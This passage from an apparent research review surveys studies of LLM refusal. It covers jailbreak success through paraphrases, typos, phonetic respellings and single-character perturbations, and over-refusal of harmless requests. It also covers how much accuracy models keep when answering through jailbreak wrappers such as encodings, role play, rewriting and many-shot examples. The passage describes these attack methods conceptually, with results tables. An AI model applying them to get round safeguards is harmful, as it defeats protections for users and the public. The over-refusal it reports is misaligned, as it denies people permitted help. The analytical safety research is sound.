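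The team, from Google DeepMind, started with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They produced about 1,000 variants of each request in two ways. In the simpler one, GPT-4o paraphrased the request. In the other, a model without safety training wrote answers to the request, and GPT-4o wrote questions that would lead to those answers. The researchers never asked either model to write a jailbreak, and they didn't use the tested model's responses to improve the questions.

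The table gives the results for five models. The columns for one, ten and 100 successes show the share of original requests for which at least that many related questions got an unsafe answer. The last two columns give the average share of all variants that got an unsafe answer.

| Model | Original request | At least 1 success | At least 10 | At least 100 | All related questions | All paraphrases |
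|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 89% | 68% | 8% | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 91% | 50% | 2% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 89% | 68% | 13% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29% | 99% | 89% | 53% | 12.3% | 26.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 97% | 79% | 40% | 9.5% | 35.7% |

The 89% figure for GPT-4o means that, for 89 of the 100 requests, at least one of about 1,000 related questions got an unsafe answer. A single related question got an unsafe answer only about 3.6% of the time.

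Errors by the judge also inflate the "at least one" figure. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, classified each answer as safe or unsafe. If it wrongly flagged one safe response in 500, at random, then $1 - 0.998^{1000}$, or 86%, of requests would show at least one success even if the model under test never gave an unsafe answer. Judge errors are a much less plausible explanation for the 68% of requests with at least ten successes. In a separate test, the researchers counted a question as a failure only if at least three of four responses to it were unsafe. GPT-4 still failed on related questions for 82% of the requests, and on paraphrases for 41%.

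The questions had log-likelihood scores similar to those of the original requests, so a perplexity measure would not distinguish them. Addepalli and colleagues still describe the results as a failure under minor distribution shifts. GPT-4o, Gemma and Qwen refused all 100 original requests. Even with 100 attempts at each request and some randomness in the responses, only two or three requests succeeded. The researchers suspect that the models' training data included these public requests. If so, the questions could be ordinary English and still be less familiar to the models as things to refuse.

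Jailbreaks may succeed because they differ from the model's safety training data, but this explanation is hard to test. It is circular if a jailbreak counts as out-of-distribution just because it worked. Testing it requires a measure of distance from the safety data that doesn't depend on whether the model refused.

Addepalli and colleagues measured one kind of distance, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each variant and its original request. For GPT-3.5, the success rate was close to 80% when they only allowed variants with a similarity of at least 0.7, and it fell as they raised the threshold. This is consistent with the shift account, but a higher threshold also leaves fewer variants per request, which reduces the chance that at least one works even if each is as likely to work as before. The average success rate of single variants at each distance would be more informative.

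A talk on the research, *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, concludes that safety training generalises, but not completely. The low success rate per question is evidence that it generalises, and the high rate per request is equally good evidence that the generalisation is incomplete.

*When Style Breaks Safety* (2025), which studied 36 models on seven sets of jailbreak prompts, reports that small differences in style unrelated to a request's harmful intent can also weaken refusal. In its opening example, a Mistral model refused a prompt that only named a dangerous subject but complied when the prompt asked for a list. The comparison is imperfect because the first prompt didn't ask for anything in particular. Asking for a list is also a familiar kind of request. Instruction-tuning data probably contains a great many such requests, nearly all of them harmless, which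 may be why the phrase makes an answer more likely.

### What misspelling does to refusal

The bookshop's chatbot should refuse to reveal a novel's ending even if the customer types "novle". In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested whether misspelling makes models more likely to comply with requests they might be expected to refuse. They collected 440 such requests, ten in each of 44 categories, and rewrote each in 20 ways. A response counts as compliance if it gives substantial help, even if it opens with a warning. Any other response, including nonsense, counts as refusal.

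The table shows how often eight models complied with the original requests, and by how many percentage points that rate changed after some of the rewrites. The last column averages the changes for Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi.

| Model | As worded | Misspelt | Technical terms | Logical appeal | Three Indian languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +5 | +19 | +60 | -1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 0 | +15 | +52 | +21 |
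| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +8 | +10 | +38 | +33 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | +1 | +10 | +43 | +27 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | +12 | +17 | +67 | +57 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | -2 | +13 | +38 | -23 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | +2 | +16 | +13 | -45 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | +1 | +8 | +11 | -39 |

Misspelling raised compliance by an average of 3.4 points. With 440 requests, a change of five or six points can easily be chance, so only the increases for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B stand out. Logical appeals, which persuade in fluent English, raised compliance by an average of 40 points. How strange a prompt looks is therefore a poor guide to whether it gets past refusal. Distribution shift could still explain these results if persuasive requests are rarer in safety data than misspelt ones, but only the developers can check that.

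The results for the Indian languages fit mismatched generalisation better. Compliance rose in GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma, which could follow the translated requests but refused them less reliably. It fell in Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat, which handled these languages poorly and so gave little useful help. GPT-4o could also follow the requests but complied about as often as in English, presumably because its safety training carried over. Encoded requests show a similar pattern. Most models couldn't decode them and complied less often, but GPT-4o's compliance rose by 12 and 16 points for two of the four encodings.

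The same problem affects the figures for misspelling. If a typo makes a model misunderstand a harmful request and give a useless answer, SORRY-Bench counts the answer as a refusal. A small change in compliance could therefore be the net effect of weaker refusal, which raises compliance, and worse comprehension, which lowers it.

Average compliance also hides changes that cancel out. In *Can Typos Cause Harm?* (Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026), several open models received harmful requests with realistic, accidental-looking changes, including typos and paraphrases. The changes made the models' behaviour less stable in both directions, and some unsafe responses turned into refusals. Let $a$ be the share of requests that flip from refusal to compliance, and $b$ the share that flip the other way. Then

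$$\text{change in compliance} = a - b, \qquad \text{share of requests that flip} = a + b$$

For Llama 3 70B, misspelling raised compliance by one percentage point, or about four requests out of 440. This could mean that four requests flipped to compliance and none to refusal, or that 34 flipped to compliance and 30 to refusal. The net change is the same, but in the second case the model's refusals would be much less dependable.

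A high flip rate doesn't by itself show that typos are responsible. Xie and colleagues generated responses with some randomness, so a few would flip even if the same request were sent twice. A study of flips needs to measure this baseline by repeating identical requests. It should also count typos separately from paraphrases, which can change a request's emphasis as well as its wording.

A misspelling could defeat refusal by changing how the tokenizer splits sensitive words. In *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) mixed languages and deliberately respelt words while preserving their sound, as people do in text messages. The tokenizer then split sensitive words into harmless-looking pieces. The models still understood the requests, but those pieces had lower attribution scores, which estimate how much each token contributed to the output.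 The words that should have led to a refusal therefore apparently had less influence.

Busigin and Pinter found that models can rebuild many split words within their first few layers, but refusal can still fail after the model has understood the request. Perhaps the rebuilt vector is close enough to the normal one for the model to use the word's meaning, but too different to trigger a refusal learned from correctly spelt examples. That would be the same failure as in the artificial language, though Aswal and Jaiswal's respellings are too systematic to be used to estimate how often an accidental typo causes it.

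A misspelling can also weaken refusal by matching a pattern the model learned in training. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, found that one stray character made most of the open models they tested very likely to produce harmful output. Claude and GPT-3.5 behaved the same way. The researchers traced the effect to the contexts in which that character appears as a separate token in training data. These contexts encourage the model to answer with a list or other formatted text, which overrides its training to refuse. If this explanation is right, the failure is closer to competing objectives than to mismatched generalisation, because the character triggers a familiar pattern. Lin and colleagues chose the character deliberately, and a random typo would seldom have the same effect.

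Refusal can weaken even when the prompt stays the same. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani, Eskandari Miandoab and Scheutz (2025) added random noise to the internal vectors of Llama, Gemma and other open models, which raised the rate of harmful output by up to 30%. Deeper safety training gave little extra protection. A typo also disturbs those vectors, though less randomly, so some of its effect on refusal may come from the disturbance itself, however common the misspelling is in the training data.

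### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. A chatbot that has learned to avoid certain words may decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. These refusals matter because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a model refuses 2% of the rest, it turns away about 20 harmless requests for every harmful one it receives.

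*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) shows that more safety training can make a model refuse more harmless requests. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on between 256 and 2,048 safety examples whose responses contained only a statement of refusal. They then tested it on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On the XSTest test set, it complied with 48% of these requests after training on 256 examples, 32% after 512, 24% after 1,024 and 16% after 2,048. With the smallest training set, it already complied with 3% or less of harmful requests, so the extra examples mainly increased its refusals of harmless ones.

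Changing the content of the training responses helped far more than changing the number of them. When the responses contained only a rationale, without a statement of refusal, the model complied with 71% to 75% of the look-alikes at the three smaller training sizes. Its compliance with harmful requests rose slightly, to between 1% and 6% depending on the test set and the number of examples. When the responses contained both a statement and a rationale, the model complied with 36% to 39% of the look-alikes, about the same as with a statement alone.

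Short, uniform refusals may teach a model to react to surface features such as alarming words. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that a similar reliance on surface features causes the failures on fluent questions. A model that relies on such features would refuse the question about the frozen program and miss a dangerous request in bland language.

Wei and colleagues saw this kind of trade-off in Claude v1.3. The model resisted role-play jailbreaks, but it also refused a harmless control request placed in the same role-play prompts. It seems to have learned to refuse these prompts regardless of the request inside them. A test with only harmful requests would score this behavior as a complete success.

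Such tests also depend on what their designers think a model should refuse. SORRY-Bench has a category for legal advice, which most models gave freely and Gemini 1.5 Flash always refused. Those refusals lower Gemini's compliance rate and make it look safer, but someone with an ordinary question about a tenancy agreement might well call them unwarranted. GPT-4o complied with most requests for advice about adult topics after OpenAI had published rules permitting it, so part of its 30% compliance rate reflects OpenAI's policy rather than failed refusals.

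Typos could plausibly also cause unwarranted refusals, by turning a harmless word into an alarming one or by making the request hard to understand. The nearest evidence comes from Gan and colleagues, who searched for typos that made a reply declining the question more probable, but they measured how often the models' answers were then wrong, not how often the models refused. The flips that Zinjad and colleagues describe aren't evidence of unwarranted refusals, because their requests were harmful and a flip to refusal was an improvement. Researchers could test this directly by adding typos to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as those in XSTest, and counting refusals before and after.

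### Refusal in more recent models

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) audited nine models, including three large commercial ones. They used SORRY-Bench's original requests and 1,200 requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. Each model answered each request once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer was unsafe. The table gives the share of answers judged unsafe.

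| Models | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Three large commercial models | 2.5–4.3% | 3.4–5.5% |
| Three small Qwen2.5 and Llama models | 10.8–21.8% | 5.7–19.3% |
| VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model | 18.3% | 14.5% |
| Two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters | 54.5–55.2% | 53.6–58.2% |

On SORRY-Bench, the commercial models each gave between 15 and 24 unsafe answers out of 440. These rates can't be compared directly with the 30% that Xie and colleagues reported for GPT-4o, because the two studies used different judges. The rates also cover only requests as the benchmarks word them, so we can infer little from them about how the models respond to jailbreak prompts.

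VibeThinker's 18.3% rate is based only on the AILuminate requests to which it gave a final answer, 64% of the total. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the rate to 11.7%, but a model that runs out of space while reasoning has not refused the request.

Rewording had a much larger effect. Latif and colleagues tested 17 model configurations on SORRY-Bench requests rewritten in the benchmark's 20 styles, this time using its own judge. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of those rewritten in the style that drew the most compliance. The highest rate for each of four Qwen3 sizes was between 92.6% and 95.3% with reasoning mode off, and between 97.9% and 99.1% with it on. These highest rates each come from the worst of 20 styles, so they overstate the risk from a typical rewording.

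Turning on reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models changes neither the request nor the weights, so a shift in the user's prompt can't explain its effect on safety. It raised the share of unsafe final answers to the unreworded requests at every model size, from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest, although the increase in the largest could be chance. In this mode, the model writes a long passage of reasoning before it answers, and that passage becomes part of the text it continues. If its safety training contained few refusals after such passages, the reasoning itself could move the model away from its training distribution. Latif and colleagues raise the possibility that reasoning instead creates a conflict between finishing the task and refusing it. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

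## How accurate a model is when it answers through a jailbreak prompt

A model that doesn't refuse a jailbreak prompt may still answer incorrectly. For example, a bookshop chatbot might write a scene in which one of two librarians reveals a novel's murderer but names the wrong character. How much accuracy a model loses depends heavily on the prompt and the model. With some prompts, older models lost most of their accuracy, while the most capable model in a 2026 study lost less than a tenth of its accuracy on average.

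### Why harmful answers are hard to grade

Studies of jailbreak prompts usually report a success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the prompt worked. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much this rate depends on the grader. They tried eight jailbreak methods on three open models with 50 harmful requests and graded the responses in three ways. The simplest grader, keyword matching, counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals. By this measure, translating the requests into languages with little training text succeeded 96.0% of the time. The rate was 2.7% when a language model graded the same responses on how specific and convincing they were.

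Many responses that passed the keyword test didn't answer the request. For Vicuna, one of the three models, the researchers read one selected response to each of the 50 requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

The lower figure isn't necessarily correct. The third grader, a classifier trained on human preferences, accepted 62.7% of the translation attacks. It accepted none of the attacks that set the request in a fictional scenario, while the language model accepted 37.3% of them. Nguyen and colleagues point out that finding each grader's mistakes would require independent labels for individual responses.

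Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had collected labels of this kind. Five people rated 1,361 responses to prompts from 17 jailbreak methods, and the researchers compared the median ratings with the scores of automatic graders. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overrated the responses by 0.48 on average. Its ranking of the methods had a correlation of -0.39 with the human ranking, so the methods it favoured tended to be the ones that people rated poorly. The researchers' own grader, a language model with scoring instructions, overrated responses by only 0.01, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human one. It uses the formula

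$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A reply that agrees to help but says nothing specific or convincing scores 0, the same as a refusal.

However, an answer can be specific, convincing and wrong. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) sorts failed answers into those that are unrelated to the request, those that are superficial and those that are factually wrong or unworkable. A grader needs knowledge of the subject to recognise the last kind. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that language models used as graders also overestimate the harm in replies that introduce a step-by-step guide but stop before giving the steps. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), these graders are better at spotting explicit violence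 than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

Expert human graders would solve only part of the problem. If a model gives poor instructions in response to a jailbreak prompt, the prompt may have made the answer worse, or the model may never have been able to give a better one. To tell which, researchers need to know how well the same model answers when it has no reason to refuse.

### Harmless questions with known answers

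Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around both difficulties by making models refuse questions that are easy to mark. Answers that break the bookshop's rule are also easy to mark, because anyone with the book can check whether the chatbot gave the right ending. The researchers used 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge relevant to dangerous weapons. They also used MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty.

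The researchers made Meta's Llama 3.1 models refuse these subjects, either by placing a standing instruction before the conversation or by fine-tuning the models on examples of refusals. The 70-billion-parameter model refused 99.6% of the GSM8K problems with the instruction and 95.5% after fine-tuning. They then applied eight jailbreak methods and graded any answers the models gave.

Their measure, the jailbreak tax, depends on three quantities. The success rate $S$ is the share of questions that the model answers instead of refusing. The utility $U$ is the share of those answers that are correct. The baseline $B$ is the accuracy of the same model before the researchers taught it to refuse. The tax is the share of the baseline that disappears:

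$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{B - U}{B}$$

Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9% of the GSM8K problems. With the most damaging method, the tax was 91%, so

$$U = 93.9\% \times (1 - 0.91) \approx 8.5\%$$

Out of 100 answers that the model gave through this wrapper, eight or nine were right, compared with about 94 normally. The formula doesn't include the success rate, which is the share of questions that get an answer, but this rate matters to an attacker. If the method hypothetically got answers to half of the questions, asking 100 questions would produce about four right answers.

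The paper's text defines success as a correct answer in the required format. This must be a mistake, because the utility would then always be 100%. The formulas only make sense if any answer in the required format counts as a success, correct or not.

Leaving out refusals can also bias the tax, because the baseline covers all the questions but the utility covers only those the model answered. The tax will look too low if a wrapper mostly gets past refusal on easy questions, and too high if it mostly does so on hard ones. This matters most for methods that rarely work, such as one that got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions.

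Teaching a model to refuse probably did not damage its knowledge of the subject, so it is unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy under jailbreak prompts. The model recovered nearly all of its accuracy when the instruction to refuse was directly countermanded or when further fine-tuning undid the refusals. A model taught to refuse mathematics also kept its accuracy on humanities and social science questions, which it had not been taught to refuse. It scored 83.6% on them before learning to refuse mathematics and slightly more afterwards.

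### Which wrappers cost the most

Jailbreak prompts that leave the question unchanged tended to reduce accuracy only slightly. One method puts a long series of examples of an assistant answering forbidden requests before the question. It largely preserved accuracy on both GSM8K and WMDP, although it seldom overcame refusals on WMDP.

The methods that reduce accuracy most reword the question or surround it with new material. The 91% loss came from a method in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request until the target model answers. Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 44.5% of the hardest MATH problems, but the same method reduced its accuracy on them by more than 80%, to below 9%. Translation and another rewriting method each reduced accuracy on these problems by more than 40%.

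A model can't solve a mathematics problem if the rewriting has dropped one of the numbers. Some of the accuracy loss may come from questions damaged in this way, much as a typo in a numeral can change the right answer. To prevent this, Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model in the second of these methods to keep the core information intact. Accuracy still fell by more than 40% with that method, which suggests that missing information isn't the whole explanation, provided that the rewriting model followed the instruction.

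Even jailbreak prompts that lower accuracy only slightly sometimes lead to odd mistakes. In one published example, the model correctly calculated that one worker would earn 20 more kilograms of cargo than another after 20 shipments. The researchers then changed the cargo to contraband and added a long series of examples to get past the refusal. The model divided the 20 shipments between one worker's different pay rates, although nothing in the problem called for it, and answered 7 kilograms.

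A method's success rate did not reliably predict its tax, since some methods that got past refusal about equally often had very different effects on accuracy. Harder problems did not bring a higher tax either. The two rewriting methods reduced accuracy most, in relative terms, on GSM8K, the easiest of the mathematics tests.

Larger models didn't clearly keep more of their accuracy either. The researchers repeated the tests on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, and most jailbreak methods lowered accuracy about as much as before. On WMDP, the methods that most often got past the largest model's refusal also tended to lower its accuracy the most.

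### Bombs and unicorns

It is artificial to make a model refuse mathematics by instructing it to. To test refusals that a developer had trained, Nikolić and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reword GSM8K problems around harmful subjects without changing the numbers or logic. In their simplest illustration, "1 + 1" becomes "1 bomb + 1 bomb". They named the resulting problems EvilMath, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, refused 92.8% of them.

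A model might do badly on EvilMath simply because bombs are an unfamiliar subject in school mathematics. The researchers therefore reworded each problem again, using subjects such as unicorns, magical potions and rare gemstones. These UnicornMath problems are also unfamiliar, but the model has no reason to refuse them. If a model solves the unicorn problem but fails the bomb problem after a jailbreak prompt gets past its refusal, unfamiliarity alone can't explain the failure.

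This control was essential because Llama 3.1 405B solved 95.1% of the GSM8K problems but only 52.0% of UnicornMath. Either the unfamiliar subjects made the problems harder or GPT-4o had spoiled many of them. In both cases, comparing EvilMath directly with GSM8K would have made the jailbreak prompt appear responsible for a large loss that the rewording had already caused. To remove spoiled problems, the researchers kept an EvilMath problem only if the model under test had solved its UnicornMath counterpart.

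Several jailbreak methods got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer, two of them in more than 99% of cases, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%. The exact size of this drop is uncertain. The paper gives Haiku's baseline accuracy on UnicornMath as 56.5%, so a 26% relative drop would leave about 42%. But if the test kept only problems Haiku had already solved, its baseline should be close to 100%. If the researchers scored the jailbroken answers on only those problems but took the baseline from the full set, the real drop was considerably larger than 26%.

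UnicornMath controls for the subject of the question but not for the text that the jailbreak prompt adds. Adding the same jailbreak prompts to the unicorn problems would show how much the extra text lowers accuracy when the model has no reason to refuse.

### Newer Claude models

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put harmless questions inside jailbreak prompts and found that more capable models lost much less accuracy. This is a different team from the Zhu and colleagues who tested GPT-5.4 with typos. All four researchers worked at Anthropic and tested only its models. Anthropic may like its models to look capable, but the result isn't good publicity for its safeguards, because it means someone who gets past them can expect useful answers. Outsiders would find it hard to repeat the study exactly, because the researchers withheld the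 full jailbreak prompts to prevent misuse.

The researchers collected 28 jailbreak methods from outside testers whom Anthropic pays to find weaknesses, from expert testers including British and American government institutes, and from published research. Nineteen encode the request in some way, and the other nine use role play, injected instructions or added strings. They applied each method to five multiple-choice tests of biology and general science. Among them, VCT covers practical virology, ProtocolQA covers laboratory procedures, and CloningScenarios covers multi-step work with DNA.

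The table shows accuracy in per cent without a wrapper, then average accuracy across the 28 jailbreak methods. The last row, calculated from these figures, shows the average share of normal accuracy lost.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6 → 39.1 | 70.2 → 51.4 | 74.2 → 56.6 | 83.3 → 68.5 | 85.9 → 70.9 | 92.4 → 87.3 |
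| WMDP (biology) | 82.2 → 55.1 | 85.5 → 73.8 | 86.4 → 77.8 | 88.5 → 82.4 | 88.7 → 83.5 | 89.9 → 87.8 |
| VCT (text only) | 47.9 → 32.7 | 58.3 → 38.6 | 61.5 → 48.8 | 71.9 → 63.8 | 70.8 → 62.4 | 71.9 → 67.4 |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7 → 37.5 | 62.0 → 51.1 | 62.0 → 55.0 | 68.5 → 64.5 | 67.6 → 64.6 | 66.7 → 66.7 |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6 → 39.7 | 63.6 → 44.7 | 66.7 → 48.4 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 97.0 → 73.2 |
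| Average loss | 33.1% | 24.3% | 18.6% | 11.8% | 11.4% | 7.7% |

Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking scored higher on every test with a jailbreak prompt than Sonnet 4.5 did without one. The tendency for more capable models to lose less accuracy is stronger after correcting for guessing. On WMDP, where random guessing scores 25%, Haiku 4.5 lost 47% of its accuracy above that level, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost about 3%.

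Most of Opus 4.6's remaining loss comes from CloningScenarios. Without that test, its average loss with maximum thinking would be 3.5% instead of 7.7%. CloningScenarios seems to have only 33 questions, each worth three percentage points, because every clean score on it is a multiple of 1/33. Maximum thinking raised the model's clean score by seven questions but its average score through a wrapper by only three or four, so the relative loss grew even though the answers improved.

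The Anthropic figures measure nearly the same thing as the jailbreak tax, but they treat refusals differently. Zhu and colleagues divided the number of right answers by the total number of questions, so a refusal counted as a wrong answer, while Nikolić and colleagues left refusals out. The Anthropic figures may therefore reflect some refusals of harmless questions because the wrapper looked suspicious, as well as mistakes.

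A determined attacker can choose the best of the 28 methods, so averages across them are a poor guide to the accuracy that attacker would get. The method that most reliably got past Anthropic's deployed safeguards reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking by only about 2%. Most of the other methods no longer get past those safeguards, so their effect on accuracy is mainly of scientific interest.

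### Reasoning and recall

Wrappers reduced accuracy more on questions that require reasoning. To estimate how much reasoning a test requires, the Anthropic team compared scores without a wrapper when models answered immediately and when they used the best approach that allowed reasoning first. The difference was about 1 percentage point on WMDP and 25 on GPQA Diamond. With wrappers, models lost an average of 12.0% of their normal accuracy on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

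This resembles the effect of typos on mathematics, where an early error can make the later steps wrong. The evidence is thin because there are only five tests, which also differ in length and subject. Haiku 4.5 did not show this pattern, and its accuracy fell by about 30% or more on every test. Zhu and colleagues think it often failed to decode the question and so never reached the reasoning.

They also ran a preliminary experiment with longer tasks, in which a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training worked as a research assistant, searching the web and delegating work to copies of itself. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. With nine of the jailbreak methods, it lost an average of 40.0% of that score, compared with 8% to 15% for Opus 4.6 on the question-and-answer tests. The loss varied from 1.7% to 75.6% between methods, and each result covers only 30 tasks. With the encoded methods,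 the model was supposed to keep all of its work encoded but often lapsed into plain English. The researchers warn that a more skilful attacker might keep the loss below 40%.

### Length and perplexity

Jailbreak prompts that added more tokens tended to reduce accuracy more. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have exactly the same order, was 0.69 across the 28 methods. It was 0.59 among the encoded methods and 0.72 among the others, so the difference between those two groups doesn't explain the overall correlation. The correlation was strongest on GPQA Diamond, at 0.85, and weakest on CloningScenarios, at 0.41. CloningScenarios questions are already long, and the median method added nearly 16,000 tokens to them, so a few thousand more may make little difference.

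An elaborate encoding usually takes more tokens and is also harder to decode, so lower accuracy on longer jailbreak prompts may come from the difficulty of decoding rather than from length. Adding harmless filler to a simple wrapper would help separate the two effects.

The researchers also tested whether strange text does more damage than long text. They measured the perplexity of each wrapped prompt with Sonnet 4.5 and compared it with the loss of accuracy. The rank correlation was -0.25, so prompts with higher perplexity did, if anything, slightly less damage. Controlling for the number of tokens changed the correlation to 0.13 (p = 0.50), so perplexity added no detectable information. With only 28 methods, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about -0.3 and 0.5.

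This is partly because the longest prompts in the collection tended to have low perplexity. Some encodings turn each letter into several repetitive symbols, which are easy to predict, but the model still has to decode thousands of them to read the question.

### Why the studies disagree about model size

Every method in the Anthropic study transforms the prompt by a fixed rule, so the original question is still there for a model that can find or decode it. In the Llama study, the method that reduced accuracy most had another language model rewrite the request. If the rewriting loses information, even a more capable model can't recover it, and the drop in accuracy will stay large.

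Decoding ability explains much of the improvement among the Claude models. In a sample of GPQA Diamond transcripts from three of them, success at decoding correlated at 0.79 with success on the questions, and Opus 4.5 could read several encodings that Haiku 4.5 could not. For wrappers without encoding, most of the improvement came between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, after which the losses stayed below 10%. A model that can decode a text may still answer badly. The Anthropic paper cites a 2025 study by Guo, Sleight and Roger, who found that models reason poorly when they have to write their reasoning in an encoding, even if they can translate that encoding accurately.

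The Anthropic team also tried ten ways of asking the question for each combination of model, test and jailbreak method, and kept the best score. No single way was best in more than about 20% of the combinations. Haiku 4.5 most often did best when it answered immediately, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking most often did best when it decoded the question first. More capable models could therefore make better use of the extra step. Nikolić and colleagues did not run a similar search, so their figures may understate the accuracy a persistent attacker could get from the larger Llama models.

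The highest of ten scores is partly due to luck, although the scores without a wrapper had the same advantage. In five of the ten approaches, the answer options were in a second message without any wrapper. A model with relevant knowledge can sometimes pick the most likely option even if it can interpret only part of the question. A person with a real harmful request has no list of options to provide, so the multiple-choice results may overstate how much accuracy remains.

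The studies also cover different ranges of ability. Both used biology questions from WMDP, on which the three Llama models scored 69.5%, 79.2% and 82.8% without a jailbreak prompt. The Claude models scored from 82.2% (Haiku 4.5) to 89.9%, so the largest Llama model was about as good on this test as the weakest Claude model. The jailbreak tax could stay roughly constant up to that level and fall above it, in which case the two results don't conflict. The comparison is rough because the tests used different prompts and perhaps different selections of questions. Running both sets of jailbreak methods on both families of models would show whether the methods or the models account for the difference.

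## Whether the model's confidence still matches its accuracy

Typos usually lower a model's accuracy, as Zhao and colleagues found in most of the languages they tested, and many jailbreak prompts do too. Confidence often changed little when answers got worse in the experiments that come closest to testing whether the two fall together. Few studies directly measure calibration on mistyped questions, and those that do use unusual kinds of model.

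### Measuring the gap

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, often ten bands of equal width. In each group they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that are right. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. With $N$ answers in total and $n_b$ in group $b$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

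where $\text{acc}(b)$ is the share of right answers in the group and $\text{conf}(b)$ is its average confidence.

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and gives 40 answers with 70% confidence and gets 24 right. Typos in the questions then cut the right answers to 36 and 18, while the model's confidence stays the same. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Confidence | Answers | Right, clean | Gap | Right, with typos | Gap |
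|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 (75%) | 0.15 | 36 (60%) | 0.30 |
| 70% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 0.10 | 18 (45%) | 0.25 |

The ECE on clean questions is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.13$. With typos it is $0.6 \times 0.30 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.28$. ECE rose by 0.15, matching the 15-percentage-point fall in accuracy, because the model was already overconfident in both groups. If its confidence had also dropped by 15 points, to 75% and 55%, ECE would have stayed at 0.13.

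ECE can also improve because a model becomes less accurate. If a model is 60% confident in answers that are right 75% of the time, its ECE is 0.15. Typos that cut its accuracy to 60% without changing its confidence bring the ECE down to zero. A study should therefore report accuracy and whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, as well as ECE.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures whether right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the invented example, AUROC barely changes, from 0.58 to 0.57, while ECE more than doubles. Some researchers call both measures "calibration", so two papers that use the word may have measured different things.

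### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by the probability it assigns to its answer, such as the letter "B" in a multiple-choice test, or by asking the model how sure it is, which might produce "B, 80%". The model predicts the written percentage like any other text, so it may not match the probability of "B". Users of commercial chatbots often have only the written percentage.

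*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compares the two kinds of confidence in small open models. The main analysis covers five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 questions from each of five tests, with five differently worded prompts. The table gives results for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options.

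| Model | Accuracy | ECE from token probabilities | ECE from stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

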